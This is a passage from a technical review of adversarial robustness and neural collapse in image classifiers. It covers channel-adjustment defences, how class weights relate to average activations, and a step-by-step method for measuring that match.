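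To see what each part contained, Kim and colleagues passed it alone to the rest of the trained network. Under AutoAttack, the robust part gave 45.82% accuracy. The non-robust part gave 28.39%, nearly three times the 10% expected from guessing, although the method had selected its responses for supporting a wrong answer. After adjustment, the non-robust part reached 44.52%, and both parts together reached 46.41%.

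This supports the claim that the misleading activations contain usable information, but most of it seems to duplicate what the robust part already provides, since adding the adjusted part gains only 0.6 points. The 44.52% figure may also make the adjustment look more effective than it is. The non-robust part has values near zero wherever the mask removed a robust response, so the adjusting network could learn something from where those values occur. A separate network trained without the adjustment step reached 44.96%, which suggests a larger benefit, about 1.5 points, though that network also had fewer parameters. On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues report a small gain from the whole method, with accuracy under the worst of four attacks rising from 22.46% to 22.95%.

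Other researchers have reproduced FSR's results more successfully than those of CIFS. Gonçalves and colleagues found that FSR gained 1.6 points on the standard test, compared with the 2.3 originally reported, although it did worse than the plain network in some other combinations.

Several later methods share its premise. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) adjusts the high-frequency features that attacks mainly target instead of filtering them out, and *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a similar correction to networks that combine several views of the same object. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) also scales individual values rather than whole channels. If adjusting activations at this finer level is the right approach, a single relevance score per channel is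 too coarse to separate helpful from harmful activity.

### Robustness since 2021

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested two newer methods. EMFF (2025) combines several layers using estimates of feature uncertainty, and FTA2C (2026) refines FSR's adjustment step. On the standard ResNet-18 test, EMFF reached 45.84% and FTA2C 45.42%, both slightly below FSR. A3 reached 47.28%, or 49.27% when combined with TRADES, and 51.62% in a wider network with ordinary adversarial training. No one else has tested these gains yet, and the history of CAS and CIFS suggests that it is worth waiting for an independent test.

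The scores from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 figure for a small network with plain adversarial training is 44.28%, almost the same as the 44.00% that Yan and colleagues measured. Both are far below the 73.71% that a large network had reached by 2024.

A3 also helps explain why methods of this kind work. It passes the pooled activations through a small learned layer, instead of using class weights, to compute how much to shrink each channel. During training, A3 also produces a version with the channels enlarged by the same proportions, and it applies a penalty whenever the shrunken version of an attacked image does worse than the enlarged version of the clean image.

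Gonçalves and colleagues then changed what the module does after training. AutoAttack accuracy was 47.28% when the module shrank channels as usual, compared with 44.28% for the plain network. Switching the module off lowered accuracy only to 46.72%, so about four fifths of the improvement remained. Accuracy was still 45.92% when the module enlarged the channels it normally shrinks. The network had evidently become more robust during training, and adjusting the channels of an attacked image added little. Nobody has published the same test for CIFS, and the rest of that network may depend too much on the masks to work without them.

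The activations of the A3 network also complicate the original account of adversarial training. In the plain network, clean and attacked images had similar distributions of average activation. In the A3 network, attacked images produced an additional group of weak activations, which the module pushed close to zero. Clean and attacked images therefore differed more in the more robust network. This suggests that a network can become more robust without responding similarly to clean and attacked images, but the distributions can't refute the profiles of Yan and colleagues because they don't identify individual channels.

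## When weights match the average activations of a class

In the adversarially trained network that Yan and colleagues examined, channels with strong activations tended to have large weights for automobiles, but less so for cats. Under some training conditions, a class's weights and average activations match almost exactly, and this holds for every class. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports this match in networks trained well past the point where they classify the training images correctly, and names the pattern neural collapse.

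### Four properties of neural collapse

Write $\mu_{ck}$ for the average pooled activation of channel $k$ over the training images of class $c$, and $\mu_k$ for its average over all classes. The vector $\mu_c$, called the class mean, lists the first kind of average for every channel, and the global mean $\mu_G$ lists the second. As training continues, a collapsing network approaches four properties:

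- The pooled activations of each class's images converge on the class mean, so the spread within classes vanishes.
- Measured from the global mean, the class means have equal lengths and form equal angles, which are as wide as possible. This figure is a simplex. With three classes it is an equilateral triangle, and with four a tetrahedron.
- Each class's weights point in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the global mean.
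- The network assigns every image to the class with the nearest mean.

For a single class, the third property is

$$\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c \rVert} - \frac{\mu_c - \mu_G}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert} \to 0.$$

In the limit, there is a positive number $\alpha$ such that, for every channel,

$$w_{ck} = \alpha\,(\mu_{ck} - \mu_k).$$

A channel's weight is then proportional to its average activation for the class minus its overall average activation. The table shows a collapsed classifier with four channels and $\alpha = 1$.

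| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for cat | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average for dog | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Average for car | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Overall average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Weight for cat | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Channels 2 and 3 have negative weights for cat, although neither responds to cats. A negative weight here means only that other classes activate the channel more. Channel 4 responds more strongly to cats than any other channel does, but its weight is zero because it responds to every class equally.

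The match removes several of the ambiguities in class weights. Each channel's weights add up to zero over the classes, so no common shift remains. Multiplying one channel by ten and dividing its weights by ten would break the proportion, so the match also fixes the channels' relative scales. And with the training set as the reference, the average baseline-adjusted contribution of channel $k$ to its class is

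$$w_{ck}(\mu_{ck} - \mu_k) = \alpha\,(\mu_{ck} - \mu_k)^2.$$

This is never negative, and it ranks the channels in the same order as the size of their weights. But the match concerns only typical activity, so it doesn't rule out spurious channels, such as a water channel with a positive weight for "otter".

### Why the weights follow the class means

Papyan and colleagues explain the match using an older result about linear classifiers trained on fixed features. With squared error as the loss and $C$ classes of equal size, the best weights for class $c$ are

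$$w_c = \frac{1}{C}\,\Sigma^{\dagger}(\mu_c - \mu_G),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pooled activations over all training images and $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that also exists when some directions have no variance. The inverse is what allows one channel to cancel noise in another, and so what separates the weights from the class means.

The covariance is the sum of a between-class part and a within-class part. When the spread within classes vanishes, only the between-class part remains. When the class means form a simplex, this part is equally large in every direction that separates the classes, so its inverse multiplies $\mu_c - \mu_G$ by a constant. The filter then points in the same direction as the pattern, and a suppressor channel gets no weight because there is no noise for it to cancel.

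Papyan and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy, using the fact that gradient descent on separable classes tends towards the classifier with the widest margin. Both proofs show why the weights match the class averages once the features have collapsed into a simplex, but they assume that collapse rather than explain it.

### Which training produces the match

The original experiments covered 480 networks from three architecture families, trained on seven datasets. Papyan and colleagues gave every class the same number of images and did not vary the images during training. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, using momentum and weight decay, for 300 passes on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. Collapse continued long after training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% on ImageNet). Full collapse takes this long, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that trends toward it appear earlier.

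In these networks, the weights matched the class means computed on training images. The usual theory also covers only training images. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) treats their features as variables that training can set freely, so its model does not define features for test images.

The choice of optimizer also affects whether weights match class means. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained networks in over 3,900 runs, mostly using small ResNets and VGGs on three image datasets. Networks trained with gradient descent or Adam often collapsed, while those trained with AdamW did not. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before adjusting the step sizes, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights separately. When Zhao and colleagues gradually varied the mix of these two forms of decay, collapse became stronger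 as the share of Adam's form grew. Validation accuracy hardly changed, so a network's accuracy can't be used to tell whether its weights match its class means.

Collapsed features don't guarantee matching weights either. In the AdamW run with the best match, the features were tightly clustered and the class means were close to a simplex, but the mismatch with the weights was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for gradient descent and 0.17 for Adam. Untrained networks start at about 1.4, the distance between two unrelated unit vectors. If the measure is that distance, the final values correspond to cosines of about 0.88 for AdamW and 0.99 for the other two, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The AdamW weights were therefore still closely related to the class means. Some of the remaining mismatch is probably a shift shared by all classes, which grew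 under AdamW and which centring would remove.

### Attacks on a normally trained network

An adversarial attack destroys the match between the weights and the average activations of a class. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG-11 and a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, with three runs per setting. Their main attack was ten-step PGD with the usual perturbation bound of 8/255.

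In the normally trained networks, the features of clean training images collapsed as expected, and adding random noise similar in size to the attack made little difference. Under attack, the images of a class no longer clustered, and their class averages did not form a simplex. Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the class the network predicted. The average of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of the predicted class, although the lengths varied. The attack had moved the features from near one class mean to near another, which Su and colleagues call cluster leaping. The attack could have left the features between classes, since it only had to raise the loss for the true class.

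They also ran attacks that pushed each class towards the next one on the list, and all of these succeeded. The averages of the attacked classes had nearly equal angles between them, but their lengths were unequal and the individual images were more scattered.

Cluster leaping supports the idea that attacks on normally trained networks raise negatively relevant channels because these channels favour another class. In the four-channel example, channel 2 has a negative weight for cat, and its activation rises from 0 to 3 when an image moves from the cat mean to the dog mean. But Su and colleagues measured directions across all channels, so their results don't show how much each channel changed.

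The jump happens late in the network. Su and colleagues also classified attacked images by the nearest class mean in each layer of the normally trained networks. In early layers, this classified about 40% of them correctly, though the full network got them all wrong.

Papyan and colleagues reported that collapse makes networks more robust. For 100 test images per network, they measured the smallest change that altered the prediction, and found that this change generally grew as training continued past zero error. Both findings can be true, because the smallest successful change can grow and still be well within the limit usually set for attacks.

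### Adversarial training and TRADES

Su and colleagues continued adversarial training until the networks classified all the training images correctly, both clean and attacked. The activations for both sets then collapsed around their class means, though less tightly for the attacked images. The clean and attacked means formed the same simplex, and the angle between each class's clean and attacked means shrank almost to zero. In these networks, the class weights therefore describe the average activations of attacked training images as well as clean ones.

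TRADES gave a different result. This method trains on the sum of two losses,

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}(f(x), f(\tilde{x})),$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities, $x$ is a clean image with label $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ is its attacked version. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attack changes the probabilities, and $\beta$ sets its importance. Su and colleagues used $\beta = 6$.

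Training drove both terms towards zero, but the networks did not collapse. Their measures of collapse stayed roughly ten times as high as after adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images, and the class means did not approach a simplex. Su and colleagues conclude that a network can be robust without neural collapse. They don't explain why the two methods differ.

Collapse was weaker on test images, even in normally trained networks, and weaker still after robust training. The robust networks classified fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the features of these images did not form a simplex.

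### Cats and automobiles again

The poor match for cats in the profiles of Yan and colleagues is compatible with the collapse that Su and colleagues found after adversarial training, because the profiles come from test images and misclassified ones can distort them. Suppose that an adversarially trained network with ten classes has collapsed perfectly, that each correctly classified image lies at its own class mean, and that all the misclassified images of a class lie at the mean of one other class. With the accuracies that Yan and colleagues measured, 69.0% for automobiles and 16.7% for cats, the cosine between a class's weights and the average of its attacked images would be about 0.9 for automobiles and 0.1 for cats. Mistakes alone could therefore produce a large difference between the two classes. If the misclassified cats were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the average for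 cats would point in the same direction as the cat class mean but be only 7% as long.

This calculation applies to the attacked profiles. The clean profiles show each channel's average activation for a class, while neural collapse predicts that the weights match that average minus the channel's overall average. In a clean profile for cat, channel 4 from the example would have the highest activation but only a middling weight, even though the weights match the prediction perfectly. Some of the strong responses to cats outside the top 25 channels could therefore come from channels that respond strongly to most classes.

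Collapse also depends on how long the network is trained. Su and colleagues trained until no attacked training image fooled the network, but robustness on test images often peaks much earlier. A network saved at that peak may therefore not have collapsed yet.

### Many classes and uneven classes

A simplex with $C$ corners fits into a space of $d$ dimensions only if $C \leq d + 1$. A ResNet-50, with 2,048 channels, has room for one corner per ImageNet class, but a ResNet-18, with 512 channels, doesn't. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) explains that collapse still occurs beyond this limit, but produces figures other than the simplex. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) proposes Grassmannian frames, which generalise the simplex and exist for any number of classes and dimensions. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues,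 2023) reports experiments in which the arrangement of features and weights maximised the smallest margin between a class and the rest. The proof for squared error relies on the simplex in its last step, so it doesn't guarantee that weights match class means in these other figures.

Uneven class sizes change the result too. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified network whose features, like pooled activations, are never negative. The features of each class still collapse, and the class means become orthogonal, with lengths that depend on the number of images in each class. Orthogonal vectors without negative entries can't both be positive in the same channel, so in this model each active channel responds to a single class, as channels 1 to 3 do in the example. The weights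 match the class means only after scaling each mean by a factor that depends on class size, and then centring.

The weights of trained networks can match the class means less closely. Wang, Gao and Xie (2025), in *Space Alignment Matters*, trained ResNets on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 50 to 200 times as many images as the smallest. Ordinary training left the weights and class means pointing in clearly different directions. Adding a penalty for this mismatch improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 to 1.8 on CIFAR-10. They infer from the larger gains on CIFAR-100 that more classes worsen the mismatch, but the evidence is thin, because the penalty helped more on CIFAR-10 when class sizes were most uneven.

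A perfect match may not be desirable when classes are imbalanced. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) argues that full collapse is best only when classes are balanced, and proposes a training method in which common classes collapse while rare ones keep some internal variety. In such a network, the weights for rare classes may again need to account for noise.

### Measuring the match

Calling a network "adversarially trained" thus says too little to justify reading its weights as typical activations. The answer also depends on the training loss, the optimizer, the length of training, the class sizes and the images in question. Measuring the match directly takes one pass over a set of images:

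1. Choose equally many images from every class, of the kind the explanation is about, such as training images, test images or attacked images.
2. Run them through the network and average each channel's pooled activation over each class. Subtract the channel's average over all classes.
3. Subtract from each class weight the channel's average weight over all classes.
4. For each class, compute the cosine between the two resulting vectors:

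$$\cos_c = \frac{\sum_k (w_{ck} - \bar w_k)(\mu_{ck} - \mu_k)}{\lVert w_c - \bar w \rVert\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert}$$

5. Shuffle the channels in one of the vectors and recompute the cosine several times, to see what values arise by chance.
6. Divide the total variance of the pooled activations within classes by the total variance between the class means.

Suppose again that the toy classifier's cat image is typical of cats and that the reference averages for channels A, B and C are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The class mean for cat then exceeds the overall average by 0.1, 0.9 and −0.1. The cosine between these excesses and the original weights (2, 1 and −0.5) is 0.55, and with the centred weights (1, 1 and −0.5) it is 0.77. Each weight has the same sign as its channel's excess, but A and B have equal centred weights even though B's excess is nine times A's. The cosine can therefore be fairly high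 even when the weights rank the channels poorly, so it helps to also plot each channel's weight against its excess.

If the weights are centred, the squared distance in the third property is $2 - 2\cos_c$, so it contains the same information as the cosine. Su and colleagues combine these distances over all classes, which can hide one badly matched class among many good ones. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) gives a measure that compares the products of weights and class means with those of an ideal simplex, so it is also affected by uneven angles between classes, which matter less here. Checking whether the network picks the nearest class mean can't replace measuring the match, because Zhao and colleagues found that the network does this whenever training accuracy is close to 100%, even if the weights don't match.

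No published threshold separates a good match from a bad one. Zhao and colleagues note that measures of collapse never reach zero in practice, and compare them with the values in an untrained network and the best values from any of their runs. The same comparison works for the cosine.

The variance ratio in step 6 is needed because class means can match the weights while individual images vary widely around them. The weights then describe the average cat but may not describe a particular photograph well. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) uses this ratio because it takes less computation and is more stable than the original measure, which requires inverting a covariance matrix. The paper computes the ratio on only 5% of the training images.

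For attacked images, the class means should be computed twice, once with the images grouped by true class and once by predicted class. If the weights match only the means grouped by predicted class, they describe that class rather than the one in the photograph, and the attack has moved the images' activations to the means of other classes, as in the normally trained networks of Su and colleagues.
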